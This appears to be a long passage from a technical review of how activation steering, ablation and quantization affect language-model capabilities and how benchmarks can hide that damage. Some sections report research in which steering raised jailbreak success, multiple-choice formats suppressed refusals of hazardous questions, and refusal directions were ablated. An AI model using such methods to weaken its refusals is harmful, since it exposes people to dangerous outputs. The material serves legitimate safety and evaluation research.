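In case studies, Ding and colleagues compared an overlap score with measured capability losses. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on refusal with two vectors. One was the difference between the averages of two sets of activations, and the other came from a linear classifier trained to tell those sets apart. The classifier's vector overlapped more with the capability gradient (0.086 against 0.078). It lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks by 11.25 points, while the other vector raised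 it by 1.5 points. They suggest that the classifier's vector is more entangled with general capability.

A difference of 0.008 in a cosine is a slim basis for explaining a gap of nearly 13 points. The two interventions also differed enormously in size. On average, the classifier's vector moved the activations by 59.4 units and the other vector by 0.9. Two more of their cases, also on refusal, make it possible to compare the explanations:

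| Model and vector | Overlap score | Movement of activations | Capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, classifier | 0.086 | 59.4 | −11.25 |
| Llama 2 7B, difference of averages | 0.078 | 0.9 | +1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, classifier | 0.020 | 54.7 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 7B, difference of averages | 0.007 | 16.9 | +0.25 |

In these four cases, the capability changes match how far the activations moved better than they match overlap. Ranking the cases by distance moved puts the capability changes in perfect order, from the worst loss to the largest gain. Ranking them by overlap doesn't, because the case with the second-highest overlap had the largest gain. But four cases are too few to settle the question, and typical activation lengths differ between models, so the distances aren't strictly comparable.

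The overlap score is one number for a whole collection of questions, so it couldn't have predicted which capabilities would fall. With the classifier's vector in the 7B model, accuracy fell by 18 points on RACE (reading), 15 on OpenBookQA (science) and 13 on MMLU, but rose by 1 on GLUE. The model had scored only 31% on GLUE before steering, and most GLUE tasks have two or three options, so its score had almost no room to fall, and the rise doesn't show that the vector spared the abilities GLUE tests. Predicting the change on each benchmark would require a separate gradient for each and some allowance for how far its score can fall.

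### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

A cosine of zero between two directions does not guarantee that ablating one preserves a capability that depends on the other. Ablation leaves the component along the perpendicular direction unchanged at the point where it is applied, but every later layer works from the altered vector, so that component can change there.

Ablating one direction can change the reading along another even when the two are perpendicular. Let a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), and let a token's vector be (1, 1, 10), where the last coordinate stands for everything else in the residual stream. Suppose the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first. Without an intervention, the vector becomes (2, 1, 10), so its reading along a is 2. Ablating b before that layer makes the vector (1, 0, 10), so the layer adds 0 and the reading along a stays at 1. The ablation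 therefore halves the reading along a, and the cosine between the token's vector and a also falls by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a second refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, then ablated each in turn and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer on 128 prompts. Ablating either direction reduced this cosine in the later layers.

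They therefore propose a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions a and b meet it if, at every layer l,

cos(xₗ, a) = cos(x′ₗ, a)

where xₗ is the normal activation and x′ₗ is the activation when b is ablated throughout the model, and if the same holds with a and b swapped. The condition takes in the indirect effects that a single cosine misses, because it compares activations after the layers have done their work.

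Ablation shortens the activation a little, which by itself slightly raises its cosine with every perpendicular direction it contains, so these cosines can't be expected to stay exactly the same. Wollschläger and colleagues instead penalized the average squared change in these cosines while searching for directions. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gave a direction that barely affected the usual one, and they then found several directions that were nearly independent of each other.

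The independence condition would need some adaptation to serve as a preservation check. It requires a known direction for the capability being protected, and arithmetic doesn't have a single one. The condition was also enforced only at the last token of a prompt, whereas a GSM8K solution may go wrong a hundred tokens later. Finally, it concerns how strongly the model represents a direction, which isn't the same as performance. An intervention could leave a representation of "carry the one" intact while disrupting the layer that uses it. Independence in this sense is better evidence that a capability is preserved than a cosine of zero, but researchers would still have to run GSM8K.

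### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for overlap in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. Some defences assume that safety training changes the weights along particular directions, and that protecting those directions will keep a model safe during later training. This works only if those directions are specific to safety rather than involved in learning generally.

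Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained chat version, and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference by size. They then trained the chat model further, once on maths problems and once on unsafe replies. They projected each new weight change onto the top-ranked directions, and separately onto an equal number of random ones. Both projections kept about the same share of the change's squared length.

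The table, calculated from their scores, gives the share of each training's effect that remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The effect is the gain on GSM8K for the maths training and the rise in a harmfulness rating for the other training.

| Model | Maths, top directions | Maths, random | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
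| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the top directions roughly doubled the surviving effect of both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are just directions along which any training has a large effect. The three larger models support this conclusion less well, because the top directions increased the surviving effect on harmfulness much more than on maths. Rounding may explain some of that difference. The full maths training raised the Qwen 7B model's GSM8K score by only 7 points, and scores are given in whole points, so each point accounts for 14% in the table. But in the larger models, some directions may still matter somewhat more to safety than to maths.

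Their second experiment did the reverse. They trained on maths problems with some unsafe replies mixed in, then projected the top alignment directions out of the resulting change. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability, whereas removing directions specific to safety should have reduced only harmfulness. Compared with removing random directions, removing the alignment directions lowered GSM8K scores more and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

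The GSM8K score fell from its trained level back towards the level of the original chat model, so the model lost newly learned skill rather than an ability it had before. Removing the entire change would return both measures to where they started, so both must decline at some point, and only the relative speed of the two declines can reveal a separation. The evidence against a safety subspace comes from the comparison with random directions.

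### Why the stable MMLU score mattered

The joint decline could also have happened because the projection damaged the model in general. A damaged model would solve fewer maths problems and write fewer coherent harmful replies, so both measures would fall even if safety and learning shared no subspace. To check this, Ponkshe and colleagues ran MMLU on two of the models. Accuracy stayed at about 61–62% in one and 64–65% in the other, however much of the change they removed. The rates of refusing harmless requests stayed at 3–4% and 5–6%, so the models hadn't become less harmful by refusing everything.

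Here MMLU supports the geometric argument by making general damage to the model a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out such damage, because a model can lose the fluency that GSM8K and the harmfulness rating both require and still keep its MMLU accuracy. But general damage was already fairly unlikely, because each projected model lies between two working models, the chat model and its further-trained version.

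### What overlap scores leave out

Ponkshe and colleagues also used their overlap score to compare the subspaces of different training changes. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. In the chat models, the highest overlap was between harmful training and maths training. In the models trained only for safety, it was between safety training and maths training. If safety had its own subspace, the highest overlap should have been between safety training and harmful training, since they affect the same property in opposite ways.

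They also found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. They take this as evidence that models don't process harmful prompts in a separate subspace.

One objection to that last step is that two groups can share the same main subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that maths prompts give the activations (−5, 0) and (5, 0), while harmful prompts give (−5, 1) and (5, 1). The first axis holds all of the squared length for the maths prompts and 96% for the harmful ones. If we keep just enough directions to cover 95% of the squared length, we keep only the first axis for each group and get an overlap of 1. But the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly. AlphaSteer, the null-space method, relies on such low-activity directions. High overlap in the main directions therefore doesn't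 show that an intervention has to affect both groups.

Ponkshe and colleagues say their findings are compatible with successful steering. A direction can strongly control a behaviour in one fixed model without belonging to a stable subspace specific to safety.

### A side effect that comes apart from the vector

A more recent result shows that the overlap in a particular vector can sometimes be removed. Steering vectors for apparently harmless traits can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) report their group's earlier finding that the cosine between a steering vector and the usual refusal direction predicts how much safety the model loses. Overlap does predict a side effect here, though again on a behaviour rather than a capability.

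Removing the overlapping component from the steering vector undid only 13%, 15% and 45% of the average increase in unsafe replies in three models steered for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. So a cosine can predict damage even when the overlapping component doesn't cause most of it. This makes sense if refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

Li and Kasneci instead searched for the component by its effects, looking for the single direction whose removal from the steering vector best restored the model's original refusals. The corrected vector had to steer the model almost as the original did, without making it refuse more harmless requests. Removing this direction brought safety close to the unsteered level or above it in all three models. On average, the corrected vectors had 105%, 113% and 88% of the original vectors' intended effect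 on behaviour. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed, while refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 points.

When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. In another case, removing a two-dimensional subspace instead of one direction cut the steering effect from 1.11 to 0.49 points on a ten-point scale. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the parts of the vector that produce the steering effect.

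This doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who asked whether the largest directions of a weight change belong to safety alone. Li and Kasneci asked whether part of one steering vector is unnecessary, and they chose that part by its function, not its size. Researchers may be able to remove most of the harm from a given vector even if the model has no separate safety subspace.

Capabilities might be separable from steering vectors in the same way, but that needs its own test. The search protects only what its limits cover, which here means the steering effect and the answers to harmless requests. To protect arithmetic, researchers would add a limit on how much worse the model may become at predicting correct GSM8K solutions, then check the result on problems not used in the search.

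### Combining geometry with benchmarks

A benchmark can show that performance dropped after an intervention, but the drop may have a cause other than the intervention's direction. Overlap scores measure how closely two directions are related at one point in the model, without testing whether that relation affects any answer. The two kinds of evidence support each other when researchers use the overlap scores to predict a specific pattern of losses and the benchmarks then show it.

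Suppose researchers compute one gradient for GSM8K and another for MMLU, keeping the signs, and then choose two steering vectors of the same dose. The first points against the GSM8K gradient and is perpendicular to the MMLU gradient, and the second does the reverse. If the first vector lowers only the GSM8K score and the second lowers only the MMLU score, overlap has predicted which capability is lost, and neither dose nor the fragility of one benchmark can explain the result. If both vectors lower the GSM8K score and leave the MMLU score unchanged, GSM8K is easier to disrupt, and overlap did not predict the loss.

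Researchers could test this further by removing the overlap: subtract from the first vector its component along the GSM8K gradient, restore the vector's original length, and run the benchmark again. As a control, they would do the same with an equally large component in a random direction. If the GSM8K score recovers only after the targeted removal, that would be good evidence that the overlap caused the loss. If the score doesn't recover, the overlap may still matter through later layers, as it did with the perpendicular refusal directions, or the gradient may not have captured the directions that a long solution depends on.

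## What damage can a stable average hide?

A stable average can hide a large loss on one benchmark, because averaging dilutes the loss and gains elsewhere offset it. Suppose an intervention changes a model's scores on four benchmarks by −0.5, +0.3, −10 and +4 points. The average change is −1.55 points, which would pass FaithSteer-BENCH's 2-point limit on the average change, although the model has lost 10 points on one benchmark. Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the 10-point loss to 2.5 points, and the 4-point gain offsets 1 point of that.

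Other summaries make the loss easier to see. The average absolute change is 3.7 points, and the root mean square, which Siu and colleagues used to measure side effects, is 5.4. But neither figure shows whether the model got better or worse, so a reader still needs the four separate changes.

A harmonic mean gives far more weight to the lowest score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use one to rate the replies of steered models. A language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the intended concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The combined score is

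3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction gets 2, 0 and 2. The ordinary average is 1.33, while the harmonic mean is 0. This works for scores, but not for changes in scores, which can be negative.

Even separate benchmark scores can hide damage. Each score is an average over questions, so it can hold steady while many answers change. It also reflects only the abilities the questions test and the kinds of answer the format allows.

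### Flips that cancel out

Dutta and colleagues, who introduced flips as a measure of compression damage, compared 16-bit models with quantized versions on seven benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Under six quantization methods, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the mildest method, which stores weights in 8 bits and keeps activations at 16, caused few flips. On GSM8K, two of the methods flipped between 12% and 30% of answers.

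It's surprising that gains nearly match losses, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. And if a wrong answer on a four-option question changes at random, it becomes right only one time in three.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gap averaged 0.76 on the MMLU questions the model got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which is more likely to swap the top two choices when they are close. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

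Suppose a model with those rates starts with a score of 60%. It loses 5.0% of its right answers, which lowers its score by 3.0 points. It also changes 13.2% of its wrong answers, or 5.3% of the test. More than a third of these usually become right, because the model doesn't assign equal probability to the remaining options. If half do, the model gains 2.6 points. Its accuracy then falls by only 0.4 points, although 5.6% of its answers flip between right and wrong.

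Flips on close questions are less worrying than flips on questions the model knew well, because the model was already partly guessing on the close ones. But Dutta and colleagues also found signs of damage in longer answers. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23 under the six methods. A 34-billion-parameter Yi model's score fell from 7.39 to between 7.05 and 7.34 under the five methods they tested on it.

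They also read the Llama model's replies. When a prompt asked for a story that opened with a given sentence, the 4-bit version left that sentence out. When another asked it to start every sentence with an A, it capitalized the second word of each sentence instead.

This evidence is only suggestive. All the compressed versions of a model share one baseline score, so a lucky baseline run would make them all look worse. One compressed 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 points higher than its original, and Dutta and colleagues attribute gains like this to noise in the grading. They also chose their example replies from about 30 that had similar problems.

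### Divergence in quantized models

Studies from autumn 2026 confirm that stable accuracy can hide many changed answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, put 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag to two small Qwen models at several levels of precision. The table gives accuracy and the share of answers that differed from those of the 8-bit version, both in per cent:

| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Changed answers |
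|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8 bits | 49.5 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6 bits | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 bits | 47.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 bits | 67.5 | – |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6 bits | 67.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5 bits | 65.1 | 18.5 |

Both models score slightly higher at 6 bits than at 8 bits, yet the smaller one changes nearly a sixth of its answers at 6 bits. Its 8-bit version also differs from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are higher than flip rates.

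Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked at the probabilities behind the answers. They measured the *total variation distance* between the original probabilities p and the compressed model's probabilities p′:

TV = ½ Σ |p − p′|

The sum is over all possible next tokens. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.2.

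Qamar and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. A 4-bit version scored 68.7%, against 68.9% for the original, but 89 of the 1,838 answers (4.84%) flipped, roughly 46 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The total variation distance was 0.56.

The distance of 0.56 is hard to interpret because Qamar and colleagues measured it on the first token after the prompt, whereas the accuracy comes from the likelihood of each complete answer. Much of the shift in probability may be between different ways of starting a reply, which needn't affect which answer the model chooses. Another 4-bit format, which keeps more precision in sensitive parts of the model, had a distance of only 0.14 and a flip rate of 3.43%, so a fourfold difference in distance came with a fairly small difference in flips.

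Counting flips can also miss changes that a distance would register. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, two small models answered "True" to every question at every precision from 16 bits down to 2. Accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions for which "True" is correct, and no answers flipped. Counting how often a model gives each answer would reveal this pattern.

### From distance to changed tokens

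Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how many changed tokens a given distance between the original and altered models implies. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. At each position in a text, Felicio checked whether the altered copy and the original had the same most probable next token, regardless of whether either model's token was correct.

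The share of changed tokens was close to the total variation distance. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of cases, so at a distance of 0.05, about 5% of the top tokens changed. In later tests the relation held for most models, but the ratio fell below one for two models on code.

KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. If an intervention shifts the model's token scores by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two scores changes in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². The number of changed tokens therefore rises roughly with the square root of the divergence, so a model with four times the divergence has about twice as many changed tokens.

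The same KL divergence can also mean different things on different texts, mainly because researchers average it over tokens. Suppose the divergence is 0.02 at every token in one text. In another, it is 0.08 at a quarter of the tokens and zero at the rest. Both texts average 0.02, but the average square root of the divergence is 0.14 for the first and 0.07 for the second, so the second should have about half as many changed tokens.

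Felicio found this pattern on GSM8K, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Across all models and texts, the number of changed tokens for a given square root of KL varied fourfold. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, where the rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked 11% of these pairs in the wrong order, and total variation 1%. Comparing KL figures from different papers is therefore a poor way to tell which model changed more.

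### Abilities outside the battery

An average gives no weight to abilities that its benchmarks don't test. Raj chose steering strengths to protect scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, yet GSM8K scores fell by 10.24 points on average and perplexity rose by 6.63%. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the actual next token, so this probability fell by about 6%.

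On GSM8K, 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear fall, with a confidence interval wholly below zero. If steering did no harm, chance would produce only one or two such falls. Chance falls could cluster because the conditions used the same problems, but 14 are still hard to explain without some real losses.

Adding GSM8K to the average would have shown only part of this. If each protected benchmark fell by 1 point and GSM8K by 10.24, the average would fall by 3.3 points.

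All three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice, so Raj's procedure did not directly limit damage to longer writing. Adding more multiple-choice benchmarks would leave the same gap. Raj concludes that staying within a budget shows only that the intervention preserved performance on the benchmarks the budget covers.

Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide changes. Suppose a model gives two tokens log-probabilities of −1 and −3, and an altered version gives both −2. The average is −2 for both models, so the perplexity is the same, although both predictions have changed. When Dutta and colleagues plotted log-probabilities before and after quantization, the differences looked like roughly symmetric noise, which mostly cancels in the average. They recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity for this reason.

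An English-only battery would also miss damage that appears in other languages. Yang and colleagues compared steering on English prompts with steering on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The steering often kept its intended effect in the other languages, but the side effects tended to be worse. In particular, the replies became less relevant and less fluent.

The comparison covered 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept better than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects overall. This result uses a combined measure of side effects, so the ranking might differ if only the effects on mathematics counted.

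### What multiple choice can't show

A multiple-choice test can't show that a model has lost the ability to stop writing. In Raj's open-ended test, only two steering settings, both of Llama 3.1, produced endless replies. 7 of 24 replies (29%) never finished under one setting, and 5 of 24 (21%) under the other.

Raj removed the affected prompts before a language model graded the replies. This kept the comparison fair, since each remaining prompt had a finished reply with and without steering. But it also left the worst failures out of the average ratings, and these occurred in at least a fifth of replies at either setting.

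Multiple choice can also hide whether a model would refuse to answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave unaltered 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, along with the same questions rewritten in open form. The Llama model refused about 10% of the open versions and the Qwen model about 1%. Both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even on questions they usually refused in open form.

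The instruction to answer with only a letter made most of the difference. On questions that the Llama model usually refused in open form, the instruction cut the probability that the reply would start with "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. In replies to open questions, "I" begins 99.5% of the model's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. With answer options in the prompt, though, some replies that aren't refusals might begin "I would choose", so 0.5 may overstate refusal.

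The models' activations are consistent with this. In the Llama model, activations on usually refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11–0.12 when the questions were open-ended and 0.035–0.038 when they were multiple-choice. For harmless prompts, the similarity was about 0.03. The pattern was much weaker in the Qwen model.

Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. In the Llama model, the probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, which suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They didn't find this increase in the Qwen model, so the causal evidence comes from one model on one benchmark.

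They also found that removing the refusal direction from the Llama model's activations left the probabilities of the correct letters essentially unchanged. A test scored by answer letters can therefore give the same result before and after a change in refusal behaviour.

### Safety can change while MMLU holds

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six models that they steered on traits other than refusal. Steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, by up to 57 percentage points. To check whether general damage could explain the safety changes, they ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a trivia test with written answers. They steered each model on three traits in both directions, which gave six settings. The scores, in per cent, were:

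| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5–67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9–58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0–78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1–81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6 | 51.1–56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3–46.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6–33.6 |

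Li and colleagues describe performance as virtually unchanged. That is fair for MMLU in the Qwen models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where no score moved by more than 3.2 points, but not in the Llama model, which lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points under every setting.

Steering raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU score by up to 12.3 points, but it probably didn't give the model new knowledge. Without steering, the model scores 20 points below the 3-billion-parameter version, so it probably had trouble with the answer format, and some of the vectors happened to help.

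Gemma's MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it couldn't have revealed much damage. Oddly, each of the four Qwen models has the same TriviaQA score with and without steering, to a tenth of a point. Even harmless changes usually flip a few answers, so the steering may not have been active during that test.

The audit therefore supports the limited conclusion that safety can change substantially in models whose MMLU scores hardly move. MMLU scores were unlikely to reflect the change because the questions don't require the model to decide whether to help.

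A check for such changes must at least measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. With only the first measure, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Yang and colleagues include both in their suite, along with tests of social bias and truthfulness.

### Distance or accuracy?

Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability measures, such as accuracy, from distance measures, such as flips and KL divergence. Distance measures suit compression because any change from the original model's behavior is unwelcome. Speculative decoding even depends on exact agreement, since a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model keeps those it would have chosen itself. Felicio predicted the share of tokens kept from the total variation distance, with an average error of 1.1–2.4%.

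Steering, editing and safety training are different because they are meant to change the model. A distance of zero would mean that the intervention had failed. A positive distance includes both the intended change and the side effects, and we can't tell from the number alone how much of each there is.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate measures hid this difference. For example, if steering suppressed ten outputs in each kind of model, the count of changed outputs would be the same even if nine were stereotypes in the pretrained model and only one was in the fine-tuned model.

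Researchers can better separate the intended change from side effects by measuring distance on prompts unrelated to the target. Raj used such prompts to match random vectors to real ones. A large distance on these prompts suggests side effects, but not necessarily harm. If a model starts using "Sure" instead of "Yes", its output probabilities change a lot even though it hasn't lost any knowledge.

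Distance is also a poor guide to what caused a change. Khan and T added random noise to the smaller Qwen model's weights, matching the average size of the errors from 4-bit rounding. The noise changed between 45% and 68% of answers in five runs, and the rounding changed 51%. Felicio found that nine unrelated ways of disturbing a model changed about the same number of tokens at a given KL divergence, but notes that the changes may not be equally harmful. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning" and say they may or may not lead to visibly worse results.

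Accuracy shows whether answers got worse, but only on the questions in the test. Accuracy and the flip rate are therefore more useful together. Suppose two altered models each flip 10% of answers between right and wrong. In the first, 5% go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy is unchanged. In the second, 9% go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 8 points.

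The second model is clearly worse, but the first could also have a serious problem. Its losses may be scattered over close questions in every subject, or they may all be in law, with the gains in history. Listing the flips by subject, along with the original model's margin on each question, would show which is the case.

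## Can these four benchmarks still detect damage in current models?

The four benchmarks can still reveal severe damage, but strong models now score so close to the top that a moderate loss of ability may lower their scores by only a point or two. The largest DeepSeek V4 base model, which has had no chat training, scores 90.1% on MMLU according to DeepSeek and 92.6% on GSM8K according to LabIndex's *deepseek v4*. Much smaller models score in the same range. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model scores 93.5% on MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with rechecked answers.

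Developers of the strongest models have largely stopped publishing these scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models they surveyed, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They caution that a missing score may only mean that a developer didn't run the test or publish the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers more than 30 capability evaluations but none of these four benchmarks. (It does include ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles unrelated to ARC-Challenge.) The closest is Global MMLU, which extends MMLU to 42 languages and on which the model scores 94.0%.

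### Less room to fall

Log-odds make the effect of a ceiling easy to calculate. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are

log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose that an intervention lowers the log-odds by 0.3 whatever the starting score. The visible loss then depends heavily on where the model started:

| Score before | Score after | Points lost | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
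| 50% | 42.6% | 7.4 | 15% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 5.2 | 26% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 3.0 | 30% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 1.6 | 33% |

A 3-point limit on accuracy loss would rule out this intervention in a model that starts at 50%, but could allow it in one that starts at 95%, even though the second model now makes a third more mistakes. When scores are near the ceiling, a limit on the relative increase in errors is more informative than a limit in points.

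Detecting the smaller loss takes more questions, but fewer than the smaller drop in points alone would imply, because a model near the ceiling also has fewer flips. If the model loses three correct answers for every one it gains, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the loss with about 160 questions when the starting score is 50%, and with about 750 when it is 95%. Each of the four benchmarks has more than 750 questions, so they can often detect the damage. The greater risk is that readers will dismiss a 1.6-point drop as negligible.

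Treating equal losses in log-odds as equal damage is a simplification. A strong model may favor the correct answers to easy questions by wide margins, and an intervention can then narrow most of those margins without changing any answers. On tests scored from probabilities, researchers can look for this by comparing the margins before and after the intervention.

### Saturation is about ranking

A benchmark that can no longer rank the best models may still detect a change in one of them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can't reliably separate the top models and their scores are near the highest observed. Its index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap's standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less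 saturated.

If the best model scores 96% on GSM8K and the fifth-best scores 94%, the saturation index is about 0.86 out of 1, which counts as high saturation. But if an intervention lowers a single model's score from 96% to 94%, with 3% of its answers turning wrong and 1% turning right, the loss is more than three and a half standard errors and so very unlikely to be chance. The results differ partly because the second comparison pairs the model's answers to each question before and after the intervention. The rest of the difference is because Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis.

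### Older models have more room

Most intervention studies avoid the most severe ceiling effects because they use open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, many of them at least a generation old. Li and Kasneci, for example, steered models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, a common choice, scores about 65% on MMLU. A drop of 0.3 in log-odds would lower that score by about 7 points, but it would lower Qwen3.6 27B's score of 93.5% on MMLU-Redux by only about 2. If one paper reported both results, the newer model would look more robust, even though the damage was the same by this measure.

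A small loss in an 8-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about a much stronger model. The stronger model may be harder to damage because it may have more redundant ways to reach an answer. But people also use it for longer tasks, which give errors more chances to accumulate. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that scores on long reasoning tests fell substantially after ablation, even in models of only 7 to 20 billion parameters. To extend a result to a stronger model, researchers need to test that model on questions hard enough that it still gets a fair number wrong.

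### Memorized answers

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers. Contamination usually matters because it inflates the model's rank. In a preservation check, inflation alone is harmless because the runs before and after the intervention share it, but the intervention may affect memory and reasoning differently.

Imagine that a model has memorized the answers to 30% of GSM8K and solves 90% of the remaining problems by reasoning, for a score of 93%. An intervention might damage its reasoning or its memory:

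| Effect of the intervention | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | New problems before | New problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning falls from 90% to 70%, memory survives | 93% | 79% | 90% | 70% |
| Memory is lost, reasoning survives | 93% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, GSM8K understates the damage by 6 points. In the second, the score falls 3 points even though the model can solve new problems as well as before.

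GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic could distinguish these cases. GSM1k is a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic generates variants of GSM8K problems by changing details such as names and numbers. Researchers built both to measure how much GSM8K scores depend on familiar problems, but the same comparison can be made before and after an intervention. With 1,200 old and 1,200 new problems, and 10% of answers in each set flipping between right and wrong, the difference between the two score changes has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That is small enough to detect the 6-point gap clearly, but the 3-point gap only barely.

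Scores on variants need careful interpretation because they can shift for reasons other than memorization. Kearns points to studies in which seemingly meaningless edits, such as new names in arithmetic problems, changed performance drastically. If the gap between originals and variants widens after steering, the model may have become more sensitive to wording. Testing it on entirely new problems would help check this.

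New test problems can soon end up in models' training data. Anthropic tested its September 2026 model on the June release of ArXivMath, which takes research-level questions from recent paper abstracts. The model's training data also ran to June, so Anthropic couldn't rule out some overlap.

Held-out tests, whose questions aren't public, offer some protection against contamination. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, including a held-out software engineering test. Contamination is one possible reason, but DeepSeek may also have reported the tests that suited its model, or the other tests may require different skills.

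### Wrong labels and revealing options

Wrong labels lower the highest score a knowledgeable model can get, but they distort a change in score only slightly. Suppose 6% of a four-option test's labels are wrong, and an intervention lowers the share of questions a model truly answers correctly from 95% to 85%. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other three options, its measured score falls from 89.4% to 80.2%. The measured drop is 9.2 points instead of 10 because some of the lost correct answers were on mislabeled questions, where they earned no credit, and a few new mistakes match a wrong label.

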